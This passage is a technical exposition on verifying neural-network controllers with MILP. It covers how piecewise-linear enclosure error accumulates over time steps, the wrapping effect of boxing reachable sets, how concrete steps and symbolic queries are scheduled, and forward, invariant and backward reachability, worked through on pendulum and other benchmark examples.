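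Sidrane and colleagues note that additional nonlinear terms generally make a problem harder, and give this as a reason for using fewer time steps and shorter queries on TORA and the car. This explanation fits the car, which has two products, but TORA has a single sine, like the pendulum, so its extra difficulty more likely comes from the controller.

### Dividing segments among terms

When a plant has several nonlinear terms, giving each the same number of segments is usually wasteful. Suppose term i has nᵢ segments and adds kᵢ/nᵢ² to the error in the state, where kᵢ combines the term's curvature, the width of its domain and its coefficient in the update. Glunt and colleagues pose the allocation as two problems, finding the fewest breakpoints that meet a given total error and finding the smallest error for a given number of breakpoints.

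Under the quadratic law, both problems have the same approximate solution. Moving a segment from one term to another stops reducing the total error when the derivative 2kᵢ/nᵢ³ is equal for all terms, so nᵢ should be proportional to the cube root of kᵢ. A term whose kᵢ is eight times as large as another's should therefore get only twice as many segments. With k₁ = 8, k₂ = 1 and twelve segments in total, an equal split gives an error of 8/36 + 1/36 = 0.25, while eight segments for the first term and four for the second give 8/64 + 1/16 ≈ 0.19.

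The logarithmic encoding changes the best allocation because the number of binary variables depends on log₂ nᵢ. The allocation that needs the fewest binary variables makes every term's error contribution kᵢ/nᵢ² equal, so nᵢ is proportional to the square root of kᵢ. In the example, the first term would get about 2.8 times as many segments as the second.

Real functions follow the quadratic law only approximately, and segment counts are whole numbers. For their four-signal example, Glunt and colleagues therefore calculated how many breakpoints each function needs at a range of tolerances and used a small mixed-integer program to choose among them. However, their weights measure how each function's error affects the value of one expression. In a closed loop, the error matters through its effect on the safety property several steps later, and the controller may amplify or dampen the error before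 then.

### When more segments stop helping

Each doubling of the segment count removes three quarters of the error from the piecewise-linear enclosure. For a sine on a domain of width 1, the pendulum's angular velocity after one step can be off by 0.025 with one segment, 0.0063 with two and 0.0016 with four. Beyond four segments, other sources of slack are likely to matter more.

Products are a common source of error that adding segments to one factor cannot remove. For v cos θ, with v between 1 and 2 and cos θ between ½ and 1, McCormick's relaxation has an error of up to 0.125 even when the cosine is exact. With OvertPoly's interval arithmetic and a single cell for the speed v, the largest error is at least 1 however many cells cos θ has, because the interval for the speed still runs from 1 to 2.

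Replacing the reachable set with a box also introduces over-approximation error. On both pendulum benchmarks, Sidrane and colleagues could not prove the safety property when they did this after every step. They succeeded when they added queries covering several steps, ending at steps 10, 20 and 25. For the larger controller, this raised the computing time from under four minutes to just under twelve. Adding segments would not have restored the relations between angle and velocity that the boxes discard. *TTT* (2024) automates the choice between boxes and longer queries for the same kind of MILP.

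The property may also make refinement pointless. If the computed set is already far from the unsafe states, a tighter enclosure only widens the gap slightly. If a true trajectory is unsafe, no enclosure can prove safety. The car benchmark asks whether the car reaches a goal region within ten steps. The reachable sets that Sidrane and colleagues computed never touch that region, so the car misses the goal from every initial state, and more segments would not change the result. Refinement is worthwhile when the sets overlap the goal only partly, or when a counterexample turns out to be spurious.

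### Refining until the answer settles

Since the useful number of segments depends on the query, it is sensible to start with few and add more where the result calls for them:

1. Give each bound one or two segments and solve the query. If the answer is UNSAT, stop, because the proof is already valid.
2. If the answer is SAT, run the solver's initial state through the original equations. If the trajectory is unsafe, stop, because the property is false.
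3. Otherwise, compare the solver's value for each nonlinear term with the true value at every time step, and multiply the difference by the term's coefficient in the update. Start with the term and step that have the largest result.
4. Double that term's segments, or add one near the solver's point, and solve again. If the answer hardly moves, try the next term.
5. Stop when the verdict changes. When computing a reachable set, stop when doubling the segments no longer reduces its volume appreciably. If the set is still too large, look for the slack in the products or boxes.

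A small query shows the benefit of choosing where to add a tangent. Suppose the pendulum starts at rest with θ between 0.5 and 1.5 and no torque, and a state is unsafe if ω − 0.12θ is at least 0.05. After one step, the true maximum of ω − 0.12θ is 0.0487, so the system is safe. With the sine bounded above by two tangents, at 0.75 and 1.25, the maximum rises to 0.0533. The solver returns a spurious counterexample with θ ≈ 1.013 and v ≈ 0.874, although the sine there is only 0.849. Adding a tangent at that angle reduces the maximum to 0.0499, and the query becomes UNSAT. Three evenly spaced tangents would give 0.0502, slightly above the threshold. More secants in the lower bound would not help, because the maximum depends only on the upper bound on v.

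The quadratic law can also help predict whether adding more segments is worthwhile. If a computed bound moves from a to b when the number of segments doubles, it should settle near b + (b − a)/3 with further refinement. Suppose the lowest angle in the pendulum's reachable set rises from −0.30 to −0.27. The estimate is then −0.26, which is still below the safety limit of −0.2167, so the user will probably need to look for slack elsewhere.

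This estimate is reliable only once each doubling changes the answer by about a quarter as much as the one before. In the small query, for example, the maximum is 0.0543, 0.0533 and 0.0496 with one, two and four evenly spaced tangents. Extrapolating from the first two values gives 0.0529, which wrongly suggests that no number of tangents will be enough, when four are enough.

Successive refinement can be slow. *A Successive Linear Relaxation Method for MINLPs with Multivariate Lipschitz Continuous Nonlinearities* (2022) applies it to gas networks. One run finished after 74 rounds averaging 0.64 seconds each, but others reached the 1,000-second limit without an acceptable solution.

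CLIPPER, by Akinwande and colleagues, starts from its single pair of linear bounds around a finer enclosure and refines them during the search for a proof. At each branch, it can fix a neuron as active or inactive, or split the range of a state variable at one of the enclosure's grid values. A split tightens every enclosure that depends on that variable. The search therefore uses fine pieces only where they help, but it cannot make the bounds tighter than the original enclosure, so the user still has to give that enclosure enough segments.

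## How enclosure error grows over time steps

An enclosure that is accurate to 0.001 over one step can be far off after twenty-five. Error builds up in three ways. First, the gap between the bounds lets the enclosed system deviate slightly from the original at every step. Second, in a *concrete step*, the tool computes a box around the reachable set and restarts from it, and this box also contains states that the enclosed system cannot reach. Third, a larger box gives the next enclosure a wider domain, which the same number of segments fits less closely.

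### A recursion for the error

Take a true trajectory x(t) and a trajectory x̂(t) of the enclosed system that start at the same state, and let e(t) be the distance between them. Write F(x) = f(x, c(x)) for one step of the true closed loop. Suppose that the enclosed system's next state is never more than ε from F(x̂). Suppose also that F has the *Lipschitz constant* L, which means that after one step two states are at most L times as far apart as before. By the triangle inequality,

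e(t+1) ≤ ‖x̂(t+1) − F(x̂(t))‖ + ‖F(x̂(t)) − F(x(t))‖ ≤ ε + L e(t)

Since e(0) = 0, applying this n times gives

e(n) ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

The sum equals n if L = 1, and (1 − Lⁿ)/(1 − L) otherwise. For L below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L) for any horizon. For L = 1 the bound grows linearly, and for L above 1 it grows exponentially. After 25 steps, the bound is 9.3ε for L = 0.9, 25ε for L = 1 and 98ε for L = 1.1.

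In every case the bound is proportional to ε, so doubling the number of segments on a fixed domain divides it by about four. With L = 1.1, however, the bound itself quadruples about every 15 steps, so keeping it constant means doubling the segments that often. (The recursion covers only the enclosure. The difference between Euler's method and the continuous pendulum is a separate error.)

Published bounds have the same form. Glunt and colleagues' formula for the error of piecewise-linear approximations within one expression becomes this recursion if each time step counts as one more composition. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) bounds the states reachable in one step from a small cell by a ball whose radius is one Lipschitz constant times the cell's radius plus a second Lipschitz constant times the input uncertainty.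 In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) study neural networks that read long sequences. They find that if a single state variable shrinks by a factor of at most a < 1 per step, the radius of its interval settles at the uncertainty added per step divided by 1 − a, which matches ε/(1 − L). The last two bounds are not specific to piecewise-linear approximations, but the recursion needs only a limit on the error per step, which an enclosure provides.

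### The pendulum with a linear controller

How useful the recursion is depends on L, as a small example shows. Let the controller for the pendulum be u = −0.625θ − 0.5ω. This is a ReLU network with two neurons, because z = max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0). Near upright sin θ is close to θ, and the closed loop becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 ω(t)

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.2 θ(t) + 0.8 u(t) = −0.3 θ(t) + 0.6 ω(t)

The matrix A has rows (1, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.6). Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.7, the roots of λ² − 1.6λ + 0.63 = 0. Both are below 1, so any deviation from upright dies out.

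Now enclose the sine with a bound error of at most δ (here an error, not a binary variable). The enclosed value v can differ from sin θ by up to δ, which changes the next angular velocity by up to 0.2δ. After k further updates, the effect on the angle is this change times the top right entry of Aᵏ, which is 0.5(0.9ᵏ − 0.7ᵏ). That entry is never negative, so the worst case is that all the errors push in the same direction. Over an unlimited horizon they add up to

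0.2δ × 0.5 × Σ (0.9ᵏ − 0.7ᵏ) = 0.1δ (10 − 10/3) ≈ 0.67δ

After 25 steps the total is 0.59δ. In this linearised model, a bound error of 0.01 therefore moves the angle by less than 0.007 at any time, as long as the analysis never replaces the reachable set with a box.

An error's effect on the final angle depends on when it occurs. An error in the last update has no effect, because it has only reached the velocity. The largest weight, 0.21, belongs to an error followed by five more updates, while an error in the first of 25 updates has a weight of only 0.04. A query about the final angle could therefore use looser enclosures at the start and at the very end. *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (2020) similarly gives each step an admissible error so that the accumulated total stays below a limit set by the user.

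A single Lipschitz constant gives a much looser error bound than this direct calculation. The table shows the results of applying the recursion to the same loop with four values of L.

| How L is obtained | L | Bound on the angle error after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plant and controller separately, larger coordinate | 2.1 | about 20,000,000δ |
| Closed loop, larger coordinate | 1.1 | 19.7δ |
| Closed loop, Euclidean distance | 1.05 | 9.3δ |
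| Closed loop, in the coordinates 3θ + ω and θ + ω | 0.9 | 1.9δ |
| Direct calculation, without L | – | 0.59δ |

In the first row, the distance between two states is the larger of their differences in angle and velocity. The plant has a constant of 1.2 for the state and 0.8 for the torque, and the controller has 1.125, so L = 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 2.1. The controller counteracts the plant's instability, but its term can only increase L because the constants have no sign.

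The other rows show how much the error bound depends on the choice of norm. One step multiplies 3θ + ω by 0.9 and θ + ω by 0.7, so in those coordinates the recursion reflects that the loop contracts. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024), which also relies on global constants for state and input, recommends choosing the norm that gives the tightest result. Under any norm, however, L must cover the steepest behaviour anywhere in the domain. A ReLU controller may have thousands of linear pieces, and the error bound for a trajectory that visits only a few of them still depends on the steepest. *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in continuous time for two systems whose dynamics differ slightly. Its approximations loosen over time solely because of slack in the functions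 that bound how fast trajectories diverge.

### The wrapping effect

Suppose the tool takes a concrete step every time. If the box has radius r in the angle and s in the velocity, its corners combine the extreme values of both, so the next box has the radii

r′ = r + 0.1s and s′ = 0.3r + 0.6s

Each step multiplies the radii by |A|, the matrix of absolute values of A's entries, so −0.3 becomes 0.3. The eigenvalues of |A| solve λ² − 1.6λ + 0.57 = 0, which gives 0.8 ± √0.07, or about 1.065 and 0.535. The larger one exceeds 1, so the boxes eventually grow by about 6.5 per cent per step even though every true deviation shrinks. This growth, caused by enclosing the set in a new box at every step, is called the *wrapping effect*.

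The table shows the angle radius over time, starting from the benchmark's initial set, which has radius 0.1 in both variables. It omits enclosure error, so all the looseness comes from the boxes.

| Step | Tightest box around the true set | Boxing at every fifth step | Boxing at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.146 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.199 |
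| 15 | 0.041 | 0.091 | 0.273 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.373 |
| 25 | 0.014 | 0.082 | 0.510 |

Enclosing the reachable set in a box at every step makes the angle radius five times its initial value and 36 times its true value. *TTT* measures overapproximation as the size of the computed set divided by the size of the true set. By area, this ratio is above 800 here at step 25, even when the tightest box around the true set is used in its place.

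The cause is visible within two steps. Raising the initial angle by 1 unit raises the later angle by 1 directly, but it also lowers the velocity by 0.3, which lowers the later angle by 0.03, for a net increase of 0.97. A box does not record that the velocity is lower where the angle is higher. It allows a high angle and a high velocity together, so the 0.03 is added instead of subtracted, giving 1.03.

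A better linear controller would not help, because every linear controller that stabilises this linearised pendulum eventually makes one-step boxes in θ and ω grow. Let the second row of the closed-loop matrix be (a, b), so that the characteristic polynomial equals −0.1a at λ = 1. If both eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, this value must be positive, so a is negative. For the matrix of absolute values, the polynomial at λ = 1 equals −0.1|a|, which is negative, so that matrix has an eigenvalue above 1 and the boxes eventually grow.

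*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives a more extreme case, a two-variable digital filter whose output settles near 14. Its matrix has a spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) of 0.95, but replacing the entries with their absolute values raises this to 2.21. Interval arithmetic gives the output a width of 0.1 at the first step, 117 at the tenth and more than 300,000 at the twentieth. Xie and Alanwar give another such case, in which each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15 per cent, and an input of at most ε disturbs it. The true state stays within 4.7ε of the origin, but the box radius is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), or about 236ε after 25 steps.

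For linear steps with matrices T₁, T₂, …, an error made at step s reaches step t through the product Tₜ⋯Tₛ₊₁. The tightest box uses the absolute value of this product, while boxing at every step multiplies the absolute values |Tₜ|⋯|Tₛ₊₁|. Repeated boxing loses no tightness exactly when the two are equal, which they are if all the matrices are diagonal or have no negative entries. This helps explain why Sidrane and colleagues found that, for the cruise control benchmark, longer queries made the sets only modestly tighter than boxing at every step. They attribute this to inherent properties of the closed loop but don't name them. The leading car's position increases with its velocity, and its velocity increases with its acceleration, so apart from a tiny friction term its matrix has no negative entries and boxing loses almost no tightness.

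Where boxing does harm, it can be done less often than every step. One technique Revol compares is to find a k for which the spectral radius of |Aᵏ| is below 1 and compute a box only every k steps. For the pendulum, the spectral radius is 1.073, 1.047, 0.998 and 0.949 for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5. Boxing every four steps is just enough to stop the growth, and the table shows the effect of boxing every five.

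Another remedy is to replace the box with a parallelogram, which a MILP can compute by minimising and maximising 3θ + ω and θ + ω as easily as θ and ω. Each step only scales these two quantities, so the parallelogram does not wrap. At step 25 it gives an angle radius of 0.0144, compared with the ideal 0.0143. But the best coordinates depend on the matrix, and a ReLU controller changes the matrix from one linear piece to the next. Lohner's method, which Revol also tests, recomputes the coordinates at every step. For systems that switch between matrices, *Interval-valued estimation for discrete-time linear systems* (2019) uses the *joint spectral radius*, which measures the fastest growth that any sequence of the matrices can produce.

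### What more segments can repair

The enclosure and the boxes contribute separately to the error, at least while δ stays fixed. If the tool boxes the reachable set at every step, the sine enclosure adds 2.1δ to the angle radius by step 25, compared with 0.59δ without boxing. The next table combines the enclosure's contribution with the spread from the initial set.

| Bound error of the sine | Angle radius at step 25, no boxing before then | Angle radius at step 25, boxing at every step |
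|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.531 |
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.512 |
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.510 |

Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about three times as many segments. This removes most of the excess without boxing but improves the result by less than 4 per cent with boxing, where even an exact representation of the sine would leave a radius of 0.510. This is consistent with the pendulum benchmarks, where boxing at every step failed despite accurate enclosures.

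Boxing also makes early enclosures matter more. An early error's weight grows with every later step instead of fading as the loop contracts, and an error in the first of 25 updates has a weight of 0.85 instead of 0.04. *TTT* therefore spends its computing time on tight sets at the beginning of the horizon.

### Wide boxes and loose enclosures

So far δ has been constant, but OVERT builds a new enclosure over each new box. Let w(t) be the width of the box at step t, and suppose that the true loop, including any loss from boxing, multiplies it by ρ. With n equal segments, each bound on a nonlinear term is off by at most M(w/n)²/8. If the term has the coefficient κ in the update, the two bounds together widen the next box by at most κM(w/n)²/4. Writing c for κM/4 gives

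w(t+1) = ρ w(t) + c (w(t)/n)²

For ρ below 1, the box shrinks only if the quadratic part is smaller than (1 − ρ) w(t), which means

w(t) < (1 − ρ) n²/c

Above this threshold, each box is wider than the last, its enclosure is looser, and the growth accelerates. Take a term 0.1x² with ρ = 0.9. The second derivative of x² is 2, so c = 0.05 and the threshold is 2n². An initial width of 3 is above the threshold for one segment and well below it for two:

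| Step | One segment | Two segments | No enclosure error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 4.18 | 2.12 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 9.30 | 1.42 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 587 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

Adding segments helps most with this kind of failure, because doubling n quadruples the threshold. Once the box's width is below the threshold, the enclosure error shrinks with the square of the width and soon becomes negligible. The threshold is only approximate. The constant c assumes the worst error in both bounds, so a real box may stay bounded somewhat above the threshold, but x² also becomes steeper as the box widens, which raises ρ.

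If ρ is 1 or more, no positive width is below the threshold. This is true of the pendulum with boxing at every step, where the boxes would grow even with an exact sine. Using more segments slows the growth slightly, but only boxing less often or using a better shape than a box can stop it.

The runaway growth in the table cannot happen with the sine itself while ρ is below 1. An enclosure can always cut its bounds off at −1 and 1, so the gap between them is at most 2 and adds at most 0.4 to the width per step. With ρ = 0.9, a large box would settle at a width of at most 4, which is finite but too wide to be useful in a proof. Products, powers and exponentials have no such limit. OVERT's safety margin prevents the width from shrinking to zero. Shifting both bounds outwards by 0.01 adds 0.004 to the pendulum's velocity range at every step, and with ρ = 0.9 this alone sustains a width of 0.04.

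Sidrane and colleagues point out that a wide box also covers more of the network's on-off patterns, so the search takes longer and gives a looser result. They suggest splitting the initial set into smaller boxes, which tightened the reachable sets in preliminary trials. However, splitting reduces the effect of wrapping only slowly as the number of boxes grows. For the linearised pendulum, halving both initial ranges creates four problems and reduces the boxed angle radius at step 25 from 0.51 to about 0.26.

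Siefert and colleagues avoid the feedback by reusing one fixed enclosure at every step, and they never replace the reachable set with a box between steps. Their method requires the states and inputs to stay inside the chosen domain at every step. The enclosure's error never grows, but it does not shrink with the reachable set either. Twenty equal segments on [−4, 4] give an error of up to 0.02 at every step, whereas a single segment over the pendulum's true range of angles at step 25 would have an error of about 0.0001.

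The same choice arises in continuous time when approximating a nonlinear system by linear pieces. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes a fixed grid of cells as impractical beyond three dimensions, because the reachable set can spread into exponentially many neighbouring cells. A newer version of the method builds each domain around the current set, but it should not rebuild them too often, because finding the approximation and its error takes a lot of computation.

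### What unrolling preserves and what it leaves free

A *symbolic query* covers several unrolled steps at once and computes a box only at the end. Because the closed-loop constraints link the steps, any solution with a high angle at one step must also have the lower velocity that follows, so the 0.97 in the two-step calculation stays 0.97. For the enclosed system, wrapping adds no error until the final box. *TTT* defines the tightest sequence of sets that a given routine can compute as the one in which every query starts from the initial set at time 0. It adds that a short query can still give a tighter result than a long one if it starts from a tighter set.

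Other verification methods for neural controllers use unrolling for the same reason. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) separates the error of one step from the error that accumulates over many. To reduce the accumulated error, it combines several control periods into one large network, so that it replaces the reachable set with a simpler set less often. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares a single query over the whole horizon with a chain of shorter queries that each end by enclosing the reachable states in a rectangle. The chain can be overly conservative because errors propagate, but it is often easier to solve.

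When the dynamics are unrolled, the solver may choose any v(t) between L(θ(t)) and U(θ(t)) at each step, regardless of its choices at other steps. If v were too high by δ at every step, the linearised pendulum would settle 0.67δ away from upright with no velocity error. When a query maximises the final velocity, the solver instead keeps v at its lower bound until five updates before the end and then switches to the upper bound, because early and late errors affect the final velocity in opposite directions. This produces a velocity error of up to 0.84δ. The real sine could not switch like this at an almost constant angle, since its value depends only on the angle. A longer query does not prevent the switch, but using more segments reduces δ and therefore the velocity error.

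Unrolling alone does not narrow the domains of the enclosures, because OVERT still takes the interval of angles for each step from concrete steps. For the linearised pendulum, 20 consecutive concrete steps give an interval about 15 times as wide as necessary. With the same number of segments, the bound error can then be up to about 240 times as large, since it grows with the square of the interval's width. When OVERT computes reachable sets, it restarts from the tighter box that each symbolic query produces, which also narrows the later domains. A user can also rebuild the earlier enclosures over the boxes from symbolic queries and solve again. This is sound because those boxes, too, contain every state that the true system can reach.

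## Running queries over a long horizon

A symbolic query avoids the wrapping effect, but the solver has to search all the unrolled steps at once. Over a long horizon, the user has to decide which steps to solve together and where to restart from a box.

### Concrete steps and symbolic queries

In a concrete step, OVERT finds the sides of the next box by minimising and maximising each state variable, which takes 2n optimisations for n variables. The pendulum needs four per step, the car eight and the cruise control model twelve.

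A symbolic query over k steps also takes 2n optimisations, but each one contains k copies of the plant and controller. OVERT cannot begin with such a query, because each copy needs an enclosure built over a domain. It therefore takes concrete steps first and keeps their enclosures. To compute a box around the reachable set at step 10, it takes nine concrete steps from the initial set, builds a tenth enclosure over the last box, and solves a query that links all ten.

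The number of constraints grows in proportion to k, but the search can grow much faster. If one step has m binary variables, k steps have km, and the solver may have to explore 2ᵏᵐ cases. On the aircraft model, OVERT's verification tool could not finish three steps within three hours. OvertPoly completed 20. The volumes that Akinwande and colleagues report make its sets for this model seem looser than they are, because in six dimensions a thousandfold increase in volume makes each side only about 3.2 times as long.

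### The hybrid schedule

OVERT combines concrete and symbolic steps. The schedule used to prove the pendulum safe, with symbolic queries ending at steps 10, 20 and 25, has 22 one-step queries, two ten-step queries and one five-step query. Together they contain 47 copies of the closed loop, compared with 25 for concrete steps alone and 325 for a symbolic query from the initial set to every step.

The three longer queries must take about eight of the schedule's twelve minutes with the larger pendulum network. Sidrane and colleagues chose the intervals by hand for each benchmark. They ran symbolic queries every five steps for TORA and the car, but only at steps 20, 40 and 55 for the cruise control model. That model has six state variables and more than twice as many steps as the pendulum, yet its analysis took only 1.24 times as long as the analysis with the larger pendulum network. The number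 of state variables, n, directly affects the procedure only through the 2n optimisations, and the cruise control network is smaller, with 60 hidden neurons instead of 100.

### Feasibility queries

A safety proof does not require a reachable set. The pendulum query for an unsafe state at step n is a *feasibility query*, which means it has no quantity to minimise or maximise. OVERT solves one such query for each step and stops if the answer is SAT. It still takes a concrete step each time to obtain a box as the domain of the next enclosure, but it never starts the safety query from these boxes.

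For the smaller pendulum network, the feasibility queries took 77 seconds and the hybrid reachable sets took 99 seconds. The queries took under nine minutes for the largest TORA network, while the reachable sets took over 18 hours. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that this network's wide layers make it hard to optimise over the state variables.

The distance between the trajectories and the safety limit probably matters too. To find the exact side of a box, the solver must keep searching until no remaining branch can improve on the best value found. In a feasibility query, it can discard a branch as soon as the relaxation shows that the branch cannot reach the unsafe set. TORA's cart starts at a position between 0.6 and 0.7 and must stay between −2 and 2, so even a loose bound can rule out many branches. If this explanation is right, feasibility queries should lose some of their advantage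 when the true trajectories pass close to the limit.

Feasibility queries also preserve relations between variables at the final step. The cruise control property requires the distance between the cars to be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. Checking this on a box combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, even if no trajectory has both. A feasibility query considers only combinations that the enclosed system can reach.

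To prove that every trajectory reaches a goal box within k steps, the solver checks the negation, that some trajectory stays outside the box at every step. A state is outside the box if it violates at least one of the box's bounds, so each step needs extra binary variables. An UNSAT result proves the property even if trajectories reach the goal at different steps. Checking whether one forward reachable set lies inside the goal is simpler, but it succeeds only if all trajectories are in the goal at the same step.

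Reachable sets remain useful when the user has several properties to check, because each new property requires another round of feasibility queries. For very long horizons, Sidrane and colleagues describe a version that occasionally computes a symbolic box and restarts the feasibility queries from it, though their benchmarks ran fast enough without it.

### Choosing the schedule automatically

Temporal refinement, which Sidrane and Tumova introduced in *TTT*, replaces the hand-chosen intervals with a time budget. The algorithm has two phases:

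1. In the *search* phase, it solves symbolic queries of depth 1, 2, 3 and so on, all from the initial set. After each one, it estimates whether it can afford a query one step deeper and still finish the horizon.
2. When the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, it enters the *jump* phase. It restarts from the latest box and covers the remaining steps with symbolic queries no deeper than the last one.

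The estimate assumes that solving time is proportional to depth. Let τ be the longest time per step in any query so far. If the current depth is d and the horizon is T, a query one step deeper should take (d + 1)τ and the remaining steps (T − d − 1)τ, for a total of Tτ. With 25 steps to cover and 100 seconds left, the search continues if τ is 3 seconds (75 seconds in total) but stops if τ is 5 seconds (125 seconds in total). If it stops at depth 10, the algorithm covers the other 15 steps with jumps of 8 and 7. Jumps of 10 and 5 would end with a shorter query, which would probably give a looser final set.

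Solving time can grow exponentially with depth, so the algorithm also sets a time limit for each query. If a query reaches the limit, the algorithm shortens later ones. The limit is approximate, because the algorithm lets a query keep running until it has a finite solution with a relative optimality gap below 50 per cent.

In four benchmarks, temporal refinement took 20 to 70 per cent less time than the hand-tuned schedule and produced sets with similar error. With the 100-neuron car controller, the hand-tuned schedule took 400 seconds, and its sets had a total volume 4.90 times that of boxes around a million simulated trajectories. Temporal refinement took 117 seconds and reduced this ratio to 3.89. Using only concrete steps took 10 seconds but gave a ratio of 37.7. Temporal refinement saved less time on the pendulum and TORA, at 21 and 24 per cent.

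These figures come from runs that Sidrane and Tumova selected because their error was no higher than that of the hand-tuned result. A user who sets one budget in advance may save less, since a larger budget does not always give tighter sets. However, the hand-tuned schedule used data from earlier runs, which temporal refinement does not need.

### One step that covers all time

Checking a single step is sometimes enough to prove safety over an unlimited horizon. A set S is *invariant* if every state in S has its successor in S. If S also contains the initial set and no unsafe states, then by induction no trajectory from the initial set leaves S, so the system is safe for all time.

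To check whether S is invariant, the user asks the solver for a state in S with a successor outside S under the enclosed dynamics. An UNSAT answer proves that S is invariant for the true system too, and the enclosure needs to hold only on S. If S is a polygon, a successor outside it must lie beyond at least one side, so one short query per side is enough.

The pendulum with the linear controller u = −0.625θ − 0.5ω gives an example, this time with the real sine. Let S be the polygon

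θ ≥ −0.1, 2θ + ω ≥ −0.1, θ + ω ≤ 1.4, 10θ + ω ≤ 12.2

It contains the whole initial set, and its angles run from −0.1 to about 1.54. On that interval, 0.671θ − 0.033 is a lower bound on the sine and 1 is an upper bound. Even this crude enclosure proves that S is invariant:

| Side of the polygon | Worst value after one step |
|---|---|
| θ ≥ −0.1 | −0.09 |
| 2θ + ω ≥ −0.1 | −0.09 |
| θ + ω ≤ 1.4 | 1.20 |
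| 10θ + ω ≤ 12.2 | 11.92 |

The angle therefore never falls below −0.1. This is stronger than the benchmark property, which requires only that the angle stay above −0.2167 for 25 steps.

The slanted sides are essential because no box in θ and ω that includes positive velocities can be invariant, whatever the controller. A positive velocity at the largest angle carries the pendulum out of the box. A longer query can still use a box if trajectories return to it. For the linearised pendulum, every trajectory that starts with |θ| ≤ r and |ω| ≤ 0.8r is back inside that box after five steps, and in between its angle exceeds r by at most 10 per cent. A five-step symbolic query can prove such a return, and checking the steps in between for unsafe states completes a proof of safety for all time.

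S can be hard to find. A SAT answer might mean only that S includes bad states that no trajectory from the initial set reaches. Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates can also prove safety without unrolling, but Akinwande and colleagues note that these functions and certificates are often hard to compute.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

Backward reachability starts from a target set and finds the states that lead to it. If the target is unsafe and none of those states is in the initial set, the system is safe.

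Backward analysis can succeed where forward analysis fails. Suppose a robot passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. A single convex set that contains both routes also covers the obstacle, so forward analysis reports a possible collision. Backward analysis starts from the obstacle instead, and the states that lead there may lie well away from the initial set. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, used backward analysis to prove a linearised ground robot safe after forward analysis had failed.

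Running the controller backwards is impractical because a ReLU output of zero is compatible with every input that is zero or negative, and a layer's weight matrix may have no inverse. A MILP avoids this problem because its constraints relate the current state x to the next state x′ without fixing either as the input. The user requires x′ to lie in the target, then minimises and maximises each component of x, which again takes 2n optimisations.

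Building the enclosure still requires a domain for x before the possible values of x are known. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, which extended the approach to nonlinear plants, first leaves out the network and finds the states from which some permitted control input leads to the target. It then builds the enclosure over this smaller region and adds the network. The method requires known limits on the control input and on the states the system can occupy.

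FaBRIC's algorithm for this task, DRiPy, does not need control limits. It starts with the system's whole operating domain, computes a box around the predecessors of the target, and uses that box as the domain for the next round. Every round keeps all the true predecessors, so narrowing the domain is safe. The algorithm stops when the box's volume shrinks by less than 1 per cent or after ten rounds. Refinement helps because a narrower domain makes the enclosures tighter and the queries easier. If the enclosures were exact and the solver always finished, the first box would already be as tight as possible.

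Akinwande and colleagues tested DRiPy on five-step backward queries and compared it with the earlier method for nonlinear plants, which they call HyBReach-MILP. The table gives the results for their medium-sized controllers.

| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s, volume 0.139 | 2.6 s, volume 0.157 | 5.2 s, volume 0.041 |
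| Unicycle | 4,981 s, volume 1,700 | 55 s, volume 151 | 125 s, volume 42 |
| Aircraft | 1,903 s, volume 373,000 | 91 s, volume 25,700 | 1,060 s, volume 125 |

HyBReach-MILP represents the plant more precisely, and on TORA its set is smaller than DRiPy's unrefined one. On the other two benchmarks, it often reached the 900-second time limit per query. A solver that stops early still returns a valid bound, but a looser one, so the volumes of its sets on those benchmarks partly reflect the time limit.

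### The gap as an adversary

These backward sets are *outer* approximations, which contain every state that leads to the target and some that do not. They are suitable for unsafe targets. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the user needs an *inner* approximation, which contains only states that certainly lead there.

A state belongs to the outer set if at least one of its successors under the enclosed dynamics is in the target, and to the inner set only if all of them are. Computing an inner set therefore means allowing an adversary to choose any value between the bounds to make the system miss the target.

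In one example, the pendulum starts at rest with no torque and an angle between 1 and 1.2, and the goal is an angular velocity of at most 0.175 after one step. The true system meets the goal from angles up to 1.065. With the one-segment bounds from the first pendulum example, the outer set extends to 1.074 because the lower bound on the sine allows velocities below the true one. It therefore includes starting angles such as 1.07, from which the true system misses the goal. The inner set ends at 1.064 because the velocity computed from the upper bound must also meet the goal.

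A MILP solver cannot compute the inner set the way it computes the outer one, because it searches for one suitable successor and the inner set is defined by a condition on all successors. It can check a candidate set by searching for a state in the candidate with a successor outside the goal. This is the invariance query with a different target, and an UNSAT result proves that the candidate is an inner set.

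*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2025) uses counterexample search to find inner sets. It adapts a test for image classifiers that measures how far an image can change before its label might. A MILP finds the state nearest a chosen centre from which the enclosed system can miss the goal, so every closer state must reach it. In the pendulum example, a search centred on θ = 1.03 finds the first bad angle at about 1.064, so the inner set can include every angle less than about 0.034 from the centre.

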